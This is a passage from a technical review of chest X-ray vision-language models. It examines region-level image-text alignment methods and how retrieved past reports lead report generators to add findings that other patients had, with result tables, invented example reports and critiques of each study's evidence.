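Comparing sentences within one report also does little to teach the model to tell a normal heart from an enlarged one, because a report rarely contains both "Heart size normal" and "The heart is enlarged". A query could produce nearly the same "heart" vector for every scan and still match the heart sentence rather than sentences about the lungs. The model would have to learn the difference in heart size from the global loss.

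To test PCMA, Wang and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained additional networks on 1% of the labelled images to outline diseases or draw boxes around them. The last column gives zero-shot accuracy on a COVID-19 dataset.

| Training | Pneumonia outlines (Dice) | Pneumothorax outlines (Dice) | Pneumonia boxes (average precision) | COVID-19 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global loss only | 69.6 | 54.6 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
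| With PCMA | 73.3 | 60.5 | 21.0 | 40.3 |
| With PCMA and patch prediction | 74.2 | 64.7 | 22.4 | 44.0 |

The patch-prediction task trains the model to predict from the report how the pixels of different image patches vary together.

PCMA clearly helped when labels were scarce, and both of its parts seem necessary. Aligning the sentences directly with image patches instead of observation vectors gave a Dice score of 71.8 for pneumonia, the same as without PCMA. Removing the sentence vectors lowered the score to 69.4.

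PCMA's benefit also depends on the number of queries. With all the labelled images, the Dice score was 77.0 with 12 queries, 73.9 with 10 and 73.0 with 16. Without PCMA it was 74.1, so of these three settings, only 12 queries improved the score.

These tests show that the image encoder preserves more local detail, but not that the model can match a sentence to the correct region, because the networks that draw the outlines and boxes never receive a sentence.

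### Penalties for different anatomy and opposite findings

A report's wording often specifies a side and rules diseases in or out. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALPEL*, use software to extract this information and add two penalties to the contrastive loss. Each report gets one location label $a_i$ from six options: four lung quadrants, "bilateral" and "unspecified". It also gets a vector $n_i$ that records which of K findings are present. With $S_{ij}$ as the scaled similarity between scan *i* and report *j*, the penalties are

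$$\mathcal{L}_{anat} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\max(0,S_{ij}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{neg} = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\max(0,S_{ij})$$

where M contains all pairs with different location labels, B is the batch size, and $h_{ij}$ is the fraction of findings on which the two reports differ. The total loss adds 0.1 times the first penalty and 0.15 times the second.

Consider two invented reports:

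> *Patient D:* Small effusion at the right lung base. No pneumothorax.
>
> *Patient E:* Small pneumothorax at the left apex. No pleural effusion.

The location labels are "right lower" and "left upper", so the anatomy penalty applies. The reports differ on two of the 14 findings, so $h_{ij}$ is 2/14, or 0.14. If patient E's report instead described a pneumothorax at the right base and didn't mention effusions, the anatomy penalty would disappear but $h_{ij}$ would stay the same. Two reports that differ only in whether they say "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" have an $h_{ij}$ of 1/14. Fu and colleagues designed the penalty for reports with similar wording and opposite conclusions, but such pairs can receive the smallest weight above zero.

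The ordinary contrastive loss already pushes scan D away from report E. Suppose this mismatched pair has a softmax share of 0.3 in both directions in a batch of 128, so the model easily confuses the two patients. The ordinary loss then pushes their similarity down with a strength of 0.3/128, or about 0.0023. If half of all pairs have different location labels, the anatomy penalty adds 0.1/8,192, or about 0.00001, which is roughly 190 times weaker. The penalties matter more for pairs that already have a low softmax share, because the ordinary loss pushes those pairs apart only weakly.

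Even so, adding both penalties raised image-to-report R@1 on MIMIC-CXR from 19.3% to 21.8%. Replacing the text encoder with a large language model raised it further to 23.2%. The first gain may come from making mismatched pairs less similar in general. Applying the same penalties to randomly chosen pairs would test this.

The results also vary irregularly with the weight of the anatomy penalty. R@5 was 45.3% at the chosen weight of 0.1, but 40.9% at 0.05 and 41.3% at 0.15. Such a narrow peak suggests that either the result is largely due to chance or the weight was carefully tuned to this test.

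Fu and colleagues did not train their model to prefer a correct report to the same report with "left" and "right" swapped, or test whether it does. Their training compares different patients, whose scans differ in many other ways, and measures similarity over the whole image, so a model could reduce the anatomy penalty without learning where either finding is.

### Learning from boxes

Annotated regions link text to parts of an image directly, but most large annotated datasets contain labels instead of report sentences. *Med-GLIP* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2025) assembled 5.3 million region-text pairs from existing collections of medical images, with text drawn from 198 labels for organs and diseases. Of the 2.7 million images, 62% are CT, 27% are MRI, and only 0.22%, or about 6,000, are X-rays.

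Their model computes a score between every candidate region and every word of a prompt such as "pneumonia. nodule. fracture." Training raises the scores of correct region-word pairs, lowers the others, and adjusts the boxes. GLIP, the general model they started from, had an average precision of 0 on all seven types of medical image. Fine-tuning on more annotations helped greatly:

| Image type | 10% of the training data | All the training data | Detector without text, all the data |
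|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 41.2 | 82.7 | 31.8 |
| MRI | 16.0 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| X-ray | 4.9 | 86.9 | 69.8 |
| Ultrasound | 9.5 | 59.2 | 1.0 |
| Endoscopy | 10.3 | 33.4 | 60.4 |

The high X-ray score is weak evidence that the model can locate disease, because the test images come from a Shenzhen collection whose public masks outline the lungs, which are large and easy to find. Deng and colleagues also removed regions that cover less than about 1.5% of the image, which excludes many of the small lesions for which local alignment matters most.

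PatchCLIP needs far fewer annotations. In *PatchCLIP enables region specific contrastive health record and image joint training*, Bhat, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) first trained a dual encoder on chest X-rays and reports, then fine-tuned it on VinDr-CXR, which has boxes drawn by radiologists on 15,000 training images. The best version divides each image into 16 × 16 patches and marks a patch as positive if the finding covers more than 10% of it.

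The first of two added losses trains each patch to match either the name of the finding or "No Finding". The second pools all the patches inside a box, together with their positions, and matches the result to the name, so the model can learn the overall shape of a finding as well as the appearance of single patches. The table shows sensitivity, the share of marked findings that the model locates, at an average of 0.5 false positives per image.

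| Finding | First loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural thickening | 0.312 | 0.653 |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | 0.600 | 0.754 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.896 | 0.981 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 0.755 | 0.761 |
| Average of nine findings | 0.774 | 0.862 |

With a tenth of the training data, the average over eight findings fell only from 0.845 to 0.817. Patch size mattered more. On a separate dataset, sensitivity for pneumothorax rose from 0.35 with patches of 32 × 32 pixels to 0.55 with 16 × 16 and 0.83 with 14 × 14. The model with 14 × 14 patches was also larger, so patch size may not explain the whole improvement.

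Bhat and colleagues fine-tune PatchCLIP to distinguish one finding, pneumothorax, from its absence. The fine-tuning uses only two fixed texts, so their embeddings work much like the weights of an ordinary classifier. PatchCLIP can learn where a pneumothorax is, but this fine-tuning doesn't teach it what "left apical" means.

### Learning from radiologists' gaze

Eye tracking can link a radiologist's words to image regions without anyone drawing a box. *Seeing through experts' eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses REFLACX, which contains 3,032 recordings of five radiologists dictating findings while a device tracked their eyes. For each spoken finding, the method converts the points the radiologist looked at in the preceding 2.5 seconds into a heatmap, then separates the heatmap into clusters, each with a centre and a box.

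They used these clusters to train GazeX, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- predicting the clusters that belong to a written finding;
- following the order in which the radiologist looked at them;
- restoring the correct order after the clusters have been shuffled.

The horizontal and vertical positions of GazeX's predicted centres each correlated at 0.63 with the radiologists'. The model it was built on, fine-tuned only on boxes from the gaze clusters, reached 0.44 and 0.37 respectively. This suggests the order of viewing adds useful information. In the ablations, removing either of the two tasks that involve order also harmed report generation more than removing the task that links findings to clusters.

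But radiologists also look outside the finding. Lee and colleagues describe radiologists who examine an opacity at the left lung base and then compare it with the normal right side. A 2.5-second window can include gaze on both sides, and perhaps the last of the gaze on the previous finding. The area a radiologist looks at before naming a finding is therefore often larger than the finding. After fine-tuning on MS-CXR, GazeX still tended to mark larger regions than the radiologists' boxes, although it performed about as well as a model trained specifically to predict boxes.

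GazeX's attention maps are less convincing evidence. They had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the radiologists' maps, close to the similarity of more than 0.90 between radiologists. But all five radiologists spent most of their time looking at the lungs and heart, so even maps for different patients might be very similar. Comparing each map with the gaze for another patient or finding would show how much of the 0.87 is specific to the case.

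Lee and colleagues also split the data by recording instead of by image. Up to five radiologists had viewed some of the images, so the same radiograph could appear in both the training and test sets.

### Copying alignment into a report generator

A dual encoder can also help train a report generator. *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduced MedAlign, which transfers two kinds of information from the medical dual encoder UniMed-CLIP to one layer of the generator's language model.

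The first is the similarity between image patches. If $E_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of patches *i* and *j* in the teacher and $X_{ij}$ their similarity in the generator, the loss over N patches is

$$\mathcal{L}_{vis} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(E_{ij}-X_{ij})^2$$

Two liver patches with a similarity of 0.9 in the teacher and 0.5 in the generator contribute 0.16 to the sum. The generator only has to learn which patches belong together, not copy the teacher's vectors. The second loss makes the generator's attention over the image resemble the teacher's.

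On MIMIC-CXR, MedAlign raised the CheXbert score from 27.6 to 29.5 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and from 25.0 to 25.7 for LLaVA-Med, compared with ordinary fine-tuning with the same decoding method. In ablations on medical questions, each loss helped on its own and the two together helped most. Using the teacher's image features directly, without this training, made the answers worse.

The attention loss can teach the generator which parts of a scan tend to matter, but not which part a particular sentence describes. The teacher's attention comes from its image encoder, which receives no text, so the loss has the same target for every question about a scan. If one question concerns the liver and another the left kidney, the loss pulls attention toward the same regions both times.

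Some of the benefit of MedAlign's teacher may have little to do with correct localisation. Chang and colleagues found that using BiomedCLIP as the teacher also improved the generator, though less than UniMed-CLIP did. Yet BiomedCLIP's maps rarely pointed to the correct region in XBench. That test used text-based maps, so it doesn't directly measure what MedAlign transfers. A teacher with shuffled attention maps would be a useful control.

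### Rewarding reports that resemble the scan

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to train a generator on a score for the whole report. Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, present VALOR, which does this in two stages. In the first, the generator writes several candidate reports for a scan and receives higher rewards for those closer to the radiologist's report. The second stage adds a visual reward. A frozen medical model computes the similarity between the scan and each candidate, and the method ranks the *z* candidates by this score:

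$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}-1}{z-1}$$

The best match receives 1 and the worst 0. The combined reward gives equal weight to the visual and text rewards.

VALOR's second stage raised F1 from 61.9% to 63.7% on MIMIC-CXR and from 55.8% to 57.2% on IU X-ray. Extra training may account for part of these small gains. The control with a visual weight of zero doesn't rule this out, because its listed results are identical to those after the first stage, so it apparently had no second stage. Training on the visual reward alone did not converge. Comparisons with other systems are also uncertain, because VALOR's BLEU score on MIMIC-CXR is 13.5 in one table and 24.3 in another.

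### Can a misaligned scorer correct misalignment?

A visual reward can correct only errors that the scoring model detects. Suppose a scan shows a small right effusion and a chest tube but no pneumothorax. The scorer barely distinguishes left from right and associates chest tubes with pneumothorax. With invented text rewards and similarities, four candidates might score as follows:

| Candidate | Text reward | Similarity to scan | Visual reward | Combined reward |
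|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small right effusion | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Small left effusion | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Right effusion and pneumothorax | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Normal chest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The text reward alone would rank the correct report first, but the combined reward ranks it third and favours the report with an invented pneumothorax. Converting similarities to ranks makes the problem worse because it turns similarity differences of 0.01 into reward differences of 0.33. A nearly random preference between left and right can therefore outweigh the text reward, which changes little when only one word is wrong.

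The same scorer still usefully signals that the chest is not normal. More generally, if two candidates differ in one detail and the scorer prefers the correct one with probability *p*, the correct candidate's average advantage is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.5 the reward adds only noise, and below 0.5 it trains the model to make the error. The value of *p* can be high for whether an effusion is present but close to 0.5 for which side it is on.

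Medical dual encoders have some of the necessary information. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, BioMedCLIP picked out the true statement far more often than chance. But if a model ignores the word "no", a reward based on it could favour "no effusion" for a scan that shows an effusion.

A misaligned scorer can therefore improve a generator if it makes fewer errors than the generator, or different ones. Bose and colleagues did not measure how often their scorer prefers a correct report to one that names the wrong side or reverses a finding. They show attention maps that appear more focused after the second stage, but only for selected examples. Repeating the second stage with randomly shuffled visual rewards would separate the scorer's effect from that of extra training.

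### Scoring sentences and boxes together

Some report generators output a location with each finding. MAIRA-2 outputs the coordinates of a sentence's bounding boxes as tokens after the sentence. It was trained to do this on reports in which radiologists had marked the regions that sentences describe. The image encoder was frozen, so this training could change how the model uses the image features but not the features themselves.

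Bannur and colleagues evaluate such reports with RadFact, which produces several scores. A language model first checks whether the reference report supports each generated sentence. For each supported sentence, RadFact then checks whether at least half the area of its boxes lies inside the reference boxes.

Suppose a model writes ten sentences with boxes. The reference supports six of them, and four of those six also have correct boxes.

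| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text correct | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Boxes correct, if the text is correct | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Text and boxes both correct | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Swapping the roles of the two reports measures recall, which falls when the generated report omits findings. MAIRA-2's results of 69% and 80% are scores of the second kind, which cover only sentences with correct text, so a model can do well by reporting only easy findings. Recall would reveal the findings it left out, and the third score would reveal any false sentences.

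The area rule can accept boxes that are much too small. A generated box that covers a tenth of an effusion counts as correct if it lies entirely inside the reference box. Measuring recall partly corrects for this, because at least half of the reference box must then lie inside the generated one.

None of these scores accounts for findings that usually appear in the same place, such as an enlarged heart. A fair baseline would keep the generated sentences but replace each box with the average training box for that finding and side. The difference in score would show how much the model adapts its boxes to the individual scan.

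### Does the box explain the sentence?

A correct box beside a correct sentence doesn't prove that the model wrote the sentence because of what is in the box. In MAIRA-2, the sentence comes first. For a sentence *s*, its box *b* and the scan *v*, the model's probability is

$$P(s,b\mid v) = P(s\mid v)\,P(b\mid s,v)$$

The first factor does not contain the box, so the model could write "small right pleural effusion" because the previous sentence mentioned heart failure, and only then place a box to match. The box would help a doctor check the sentence, but it would not explain why the model wrote it.

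Generating the box before the sentence gives $P(b\mid v)\,P(s\mid b,v)$. The sentence can now depend on the box, but the model can still ignore the box and use the rest of the image or the earlier text. A stricter design would give the language model only the features from inside the box. These features can still carry information from outside it, because many image encoders mix information between patches. Cropping the image before encoding it would prevent this, but would also remove context that radiologists use, such as the other lung.

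Researchers can test the connection more directly by changing the box or the scan. If a model writes the box first, they can replace it with a box on the opposite lung and see whether the sentence changes. For any generator, they can apply the tests of Lotfinia and colleagues to whole reports. If a sentence disappears when they hide its marked region, but not when they hide another region of the same size, the model probably depended on the marked region. If the sentence remains, swapping the whole scan for one that lacks the finding would help show whether the sentence came from elsewhere in the scan or from the text.

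## Why can retrieved reports add findings the scan does not show?

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a report generator reports from similar past cases as extra input. A hospital can add it to an existing model without retraining, and the past reports supply medical content that a general model lacks. But every retrieved report describes another patient, so it may contain findings that the current scan does not show.

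### From the scan to the prompt

An image encoder first turns the new scan into an embedding. The system then compares this embedding with those of past cases and selects the *k* most similar cases, often three to five. Finally, it places their reports in the prompt with the scan and the instructions. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the scan's embedding directly with those of past reports and prompted the model to answer "based on the image and report".

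If *c* is the retrieved text, the probability of a generated report becomes

$$P(r \mid v, u, c) = \prod_t P(r_t \mid v, u, c, r_{<t})$$

where *v* stands for the image tokens and *u* for the instructions, as before. No separate step checks whether the scan supports a retrieved sentence, so the generator can take a finding from *c* that *v* does not show.

Suppose a scan shows only a small right effusion, and the search returns this invented report:

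> Small right pleural effusion. Moderate cardiomegaly. Right central line in place.

The first sentence could help the generator mention an effusion it would otherwise miss, but the other two are true only of the earlier patient. A better search would solve only part of the problem, because patients who share one finding usually differ in others. *AR-RRG* points out that whole reports often cover several regions of the chest, and that only some of their findings may be relevant to the new scan.

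### Similar reports, mismatched reports and no reports

Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured how often retrieval adds false findings. They used 100 test studies from MIMIC-CXR and a retrieval pool of 400 studies from other patients. They computed embeddings with BiomedCLIP and generated text with LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it.

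The generator wrote three reports for each scan: one from the image alone, one with the reports of the three most similar cases, and one with reports chosen to share no findings with the patient's own.

Idoko and colleagues define a retrieval-induced hallucination as a finding that appears in the generated report and in at least one retrieved report, but not in the patient's reference report. For example, the reference report might mention only an effusion, while the retrieved reports mention an effusion and cardiomegaly. If the generated report lists an effusion, cardiomegaly and edema, the cardiomegaly is a retrieval-induced hallucination. The edema is also unsupported, but no retrieved report mentions it.

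CheXbert extracted the findings. The last two columns give the share of generated reports with at least one finding of each kind.

| Input | Clinical F1 | Any unsupported finding | Retrieval-induced hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.201 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Image and similar cases | 0.402 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Image and mismatched cases | 0.043 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Retrieving similar cases doubled the generator's clinical F1, but it also led to a retrieval-induced hallucination in 76 of 100 reports. For one scan, the reference report described no disease, and the generator correctly reported none when given only the image. When also given similar cases, it added a lung lesion that only the retrieved reports mentioned, and when given mismatched cases, it added six unsupported findings.

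The rate for the image alone is 0.00 by definition, because the generator received no reports to copy from. Some overlap with retrieved reports would occur by chance, so Idoko and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the image-only reports with the retrieved reports the generator would have received. The overlap rate was 0.18 for both similar and mismatched cases, far below 0.76 and 0.98.

This control probably underestimates chance overlap, because reports with more false findings have more opportunities to match. Of the 32 image-only reports with an unsupported finding, 18 (56%) overlapped with the retrieved reports. Similar cases were supplied for another 80 reports with an unsupported finding, and if 56% of those also overlapped by chance, the chance rate would be 0.45 instead of 0.18. The share of reports with any unsupported finding does not depend on overlap, and it rose from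 0.32 to 0.80 when similar cases were added. The scans and the generator were the same, so the added reports must account for the difference.

### Copied sentences

The generator also copied passages from the retrieved reports. When the retrieved cases were similar, 95% of its reports contained a sequence of at least eight words that appeared verbatim in a retrieved report but not in the reference, and all of its reports did when the cases were mismatched. The longest copied sequence in each report had a median length of 17 words, and one was 70 words long.

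None of the image-only reports contained such a sequence, which Idoko and colleagues take as proof that the measure does not simply detect common radiology phrases. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a general model like LLaVA-1.5 may not use those phrases unless they appear in the prompt. Generators trained on radiology reports repeat stock text even without retrieval. For example, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* that CT-CHAT, a model for chest CT, wrote the same normal report for 28.9% of test cases.

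The copied passages themselves are better evidence. One generated report placed the tip of a PICC line, a long catheter inserted through the arm, "in the cavoatrial junction". Another stated that the right breast was absent, and a third mentioned a large goiter seen on an earlier CT scan. These details belonged to other patients. CheXbert has no label for a goiter or a missing breast, so those errors are not included in the hallucination rates.

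### Why normal scans retrieve abnormal reports

For 55 of the 72 test scans with an abnormal reference report, the search retrieved at least one report that shared a finding with the reference. It did much worse for the 28 normal scans, retrieving at least one abnormal report among the three for 24 of them.

Idoko and colleagues think retrieved reports can add findings the scan does not show because embedding similarity depends mainly on the patient's anatomy and how the technician took the image, not on whether the patient has a disease.

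Other work supports this explanation. *CheXtriev* (2026) similarly distinguishes the global features that patients share from the subtle local signs of disease. In *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, a measure of the structural similarity of whole chest X-rays performed worst of the methods tested. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Content-Based Image Retrieval in Radiology* (2024) found BiomedCLIP to be a strong general retriever on 1.6 million images from 185 classes, but called for models that represent disease similarity more accurately.

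Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared three ways of choosing reports for a chest CT generator. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording matches the reference report.

| How the system chose reports | Clinical F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between scans | 0.393 | 0.330 |
| Similarity between scan and report | 0.446 | 0.347 |
| Similarity and predicted findings | 0.486 | 0.298 |

Choosing reports by similarity alone produced wording closer to the reference report but less accurate findings. This would be expected if similar scans often come from patients with different diseases.

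However, the figure of 24 in 28 makes the embeddings look less informative than they are. If 72% of the pool was abnormal, as in the test set, three randomly chosen reports would all be normal only about 2% of the time. All three retrieved reports were normal for 4 of the 28 normal scans, or 14%. The single most similar case was normal for 13 of them, or 46%, compared with an expected 28% for a random choice. The embeddings therefore seem to contain some information about disease, and much of the problem comes from retrieving three reports at once from a pool with few normal studies. Idoko and colleagues did not directly test how much anatomy or image acquisition affects similarity, which they could do by checking whether retrieved scans match in viewing direction more often than in disease.

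They conclude that the retriever is at fault, not the generator. But a wrong finding reaches the final report only if the retriever supplies it and the generator copies it. A generator that checked each retrieved sentence against the scan could leave out the lung lesion even when given the same reports.

### Does a more similar case cause less harm?

If greater similarity made retrieved reports safer, retrieval-induced hallucinations should become rarer as the similarity of the closest case rises. Idoko and colleagues divided the 100 studies into four equal groups by this similarity:

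| Similarity of the closest case | Retrieval-induced hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.80 |
| Second quarter | 0.80 |
| Third quarter | 0.60 |
| Highest quarter | 0.84 |

The rate of retrieval-induced hallucinations was highest in the group with the most similar cases. Studies with one of these hallucinations had an average similarity of 0.944 to their closest case, compared with 0.941 for studies without one.

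Idoko and colleagues suggest that the similarities, which all lie between 0.860 and 0.979, span too narrow a range, but this can't fully explain the result. BiomedCLIP does embed chest radiographs in a tight cluster, but dividing the studies into quarters uses only the order of the similarities. If a higher similarity meant fewer false findings, the quarters with higher similarity would have fewer of them even within a narrow range.

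The added findings may also come from the content of the retrieved reports. The measure uses only the closest case, but the generator receives three reports, any of which can add a finding. Even the closest case may match the new patient's main disease but include a catheter or an old fracture that the new patient doesn't have.

With about 25 studies in each group, the difference between 0.80 and 0.60 is five studies. The 100 studies also come from only 27 patients, so they are not fully independent. The data show no sign that similarity predicts harm, but they are too limited to support Idoko and colleagues' claim that similarity-based filters cannot work.

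### Retrieved text with an unreadable image

*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports two tests of how retrieved text affects LLaVA-Med-1.5. Both used retinal photographs and yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 wrote from the patients' reports.

For the first test, they replaced each photograph with the least similar one in the dataset and added so much noise that it was almost unrecognisable. They then gave LLaVA-Med text retrieved for the original photograph. The model correctly answered 55.08% of the questions it had answered wrongly with the noisy image alone.

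Xia and colleagues conclude that the model copies the retrieved text without considering the image. The text clearly can determine the answer, but the 55.08% is only the share of wrong answers that changed, because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it correct. Some of those answers might also have changed if the added text had concerned an unrelated patient. The noisy image also contained almost nothing that could contradict the text, so using the text was reasonable. A clear image that contradicts the retrieved text would be a harder test.

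The second test kept the original photographs and looked for answers that were correct without retrieval but wrong with it. The main text of *MMed-RAG* states that 43.31% of previously correct answers became wrong, while its appendix defines the figure as the share of wrong answers after retrieval that had been correct without it. LLaVA-Med answered about 63% of these questions correctly without retrieval. If retrieval raised this to 70%, then out of 100 questions, 27 correct answers would have become wrong under the first definition, but only 13 under the second. The first definition would also require retrieval to correct 34 of the 37 original errors, which is unlikely, so the appendix is probably right.

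In *RULE*, which clearly uses the second definition, Xia and colleagues report that answers that had been correct before retrieval made up 58.69% of the errors after retrieval on MIMIC-CXR and 47.42% on IU X-ray, both chest radiograph datasets. These percentages do not measure the overall effect of retrieval, because they would also rise if retrieval corrected many of the other errors.

The problem varies between models. On the retina questions, GPT-4o scored 12.54% on the first test and 24.80% on the second, both well below LLaVA-Med's scores.

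### Stronger generators and larger archives

Experiments that use LLaVA-1.5 to generate reports are a poor way to judge how retrieval affects a good radiology system. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether chest radiographs were normal, using a balanced set of 1,000 cases. With the image alone, LLaVA-1.5 was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A model that can't tell normal from abnormal radiographs has little basis for rejecting a retrieved finding.

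Stronger models still follow misleading text. When Restrepo and colleagues repeated their earlier test of swapping in text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.78 to 0.20 for LLaVA-1.5. GPT-5 was better at ignoring irrelevant reports, such as knee X-ray and brain MRI reports. Five of these reduced its accuracy only from 0.86 to 0.84, compared with drops from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5.

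Retrieved chest X-ray reports fall between these two cases. They concern the right part of the body, so they are harder for a model to ignore than a report on a knee. But a prompt can state that they describe other patients, unlike the contradictory text in the first experiment, which replaced the patient's own. Repeating Idoko and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5, with and without such a statement, would show how much difference it makes.

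The retrieval pool was also small. Its 400 studies came from just 99 patients, and Idoko and colleagues acknowledge that a larger archive would probably contain better matches. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, tested retrieval at a much larger scale. They trained their generator on 270,790 samples from MIMIC-CXR and retrieved reports from this training set. Adding the retrieval module alone had these effects:

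| Measure | Without retrieval module | With retrieval module |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.487 | 0.473 |
| Recall | 0.490 | 0.547 |
| Clinical F1 | 0.460 | 0.477 |
| Hallucination rate | 41.5% | 46.0% |
| False-positive rate | 8.6% | 10.8% |

Retrieval again improved recall but also increased false findings, and both effects were much smaller than with LLaVA-1.5. The generator was better even without retrieval, and the archive was far larger. The system also passes retrieved reports to the generator as embeddings instead of text, which should make whole sentences harder to copy. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

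### Findings missing from the reference report

A finding counts as a hallucination if it is absent from the reference report, even if the scan shows it. If the radiologist left out an enlarged heart and the generator copies "cardiomegaly" from a similar case, the copied finding is correct but still counts as an error. Idoko and colleagues also treated uncertain mentions as absent, so a copied "pneumonia" would count as a hallucination if the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia" in the reference report.

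Both problems inflate the rate of 0.76. CheXbert also misses some errors, such as a finding reported on the wrong side or a false comparison with an earlier scan, which lowers the rate. Radiologists would have to check the added findings against the images to establish the true rate. But incomplete references are unlikely to explain most of the increase from 0.32 to 0.80, since the image-only reports were compared with the same references.

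### What retrieval gains

In 55 of the 100 studies, adding retrieved similar cases also led LLaVA-1.5 to report a correct finding that it had missed with the image alone. The retrieved reports shared a finding with the reference report in the same number of studies. If these were the same studies, LLaVA-1.5 picked up a correct finding whenever the retrieved reports contained one, which fits its tendency to copy both correct and false findings.

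The omission rate fell only from 0.80 to 0.74. This is consistent with the 55 recoveries if the rate counts every report that misses at least one finding, because a report that recovers one of three missed findings is still counted.

Clinical F1 can double while false findings multiply because a report that misses every true finding scores 0, even if it adds no false ones. In the earlier example, the reference mentioned only an effusion, and the generated report listed an effusion, cardiomegaly and edema. Two of its three findings are false, but its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.50.

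The benefit of retrieval depends heavily on the retriever. In the *MMed-RAG* study, LLaVA-Med answered 75.5% of questions about IU X-ray correctly without retrieval. Accuracy rose to 84.8% with a retriever trained for radiology and to 79.1% with a fine-tuned BiomedCLIP, but fell to 72.1% with another general retriever.

Retrieved reports can be more useful than direct access to the scan. In the chest CT experiments, a language model that received only retrieved reports reached a clinical F1 of 0.417, compared with 0.294 for a version fine-tuned to use image tokens. The retrieved reports still reflected the scan, because the system chose them partly by the findings that a classifier predicted from it. Adding a list of these predicted findings to the reports raised F1 to 0.497.

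Retrieved reports can help a model catch disease it would otherwise miss, but a patient with a normal chest gets no such benefit. For that patient, a finding copied from a retrieved report could lead to unnecessary scans or referrals.

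## How can retrieved reports be tied to what the scan shows?

To keep retrieved reports from adding other patients' findings, developers can search for text about single regions instead of whole reports, discard some of the results, limit how much the results influence the generator, or train the generator to rely less on them when they conflict with the scan.

### Searching by region

Suppose a new scan shows a small right effusion and a normal heart, and the archive holds two invented reports:

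> *Patient F:* Small right pleural effusion. Moderate cardiomegaly.
>
> *Patient G:* No pleural effusion. Heart size normal.

With these invented similarities to the new scan, a search by region returns different text from a search by whole scan:

| Part compared | Patient F | Patient G | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scan | 0.95 | 0.93 | Patient F's full report |
| Right lung base | 0.90 | 0.60 | "Small right pleural effusion" |
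| Heart | 0.55 | 0.92 | "Heart size normal" |

The whole-scan search retrieves the mention of cardiomegaly from patient F's report. The regional search takes each sentence from the patient whose region looks most similar, so both sentences are true of the new scan. But this result depends on how the archive divides the text. If patient F's report had said "Small right effusion and moderate cardiomegaly" in one sentence, the regional search would have retrieved both findings together.

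*AR-RRG* combines both kinds of search. A detector draws boxes around possible findings in the training scans, and a set of rules links each box to the report sentence that describes it. For each box in a new scan, the system retrieves three of these sentences, preferring those linked to training boxes with the same type of finding and the most similar embeddings. It also retrieves one whole report as a template, ideally with the same findings as the new scan. If no such report exists, the system accepts one with additional findings, so unrelated findings can still enter through the template.

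The system then tries to recover findings the detector missed. It looks up the ten past scans most similar to the new one and adds any finding that more than six of them share.

The ablation on MIMIC-CXR adds one part at a time. RadGraph F1 measures the overlap in findings and in the relations between them, such as where a finding is located.

| Version | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
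| Detected findings only | 0.543 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| + whole report as template | 0.548 | 0.172 | 0.145 |
| + sentences for each box | 0.526 | 0.185 | 0.221 |
| + findings shared by similar scans | 0.582 | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| + image tokens and fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.348 | 0.352 |

The sentences retrieved for each box raised RadGraph F1 by half but lowered micro-F1. *AR-RRG* attributes the drop to the style of the retrieved text. The detector's errors are another likely cause. On MS-CXR, its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 69% for cardiomegaly but only 4.5% for atelectasis and 2.2% for lung opacity. If a box is in the wrong place, the system retrieves a description of another patient's disease for a region that may be healthy.

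The largest gain in micro-F1 came from the step that returns to whole-scan similarity. It added 1,087 correct findings but also 625 false ones. Of the pleural effusions it added, 69% were correct, compared with 25% of the consolidations.

An intensive-care patient's report shows how such a finding can be correct without coming from the scan. Before this step, the generated report stated that there were no support devices. Afterward it named an endotracheal tube, an orogastric tube and a right jugular catheter, all of which the patient had. The language model receives image tokens only in the final version, and the detector does not detect devices, so the three devices probably came from the reports of similar patients, although the generated report described them as visible.

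### Adding the previous scan

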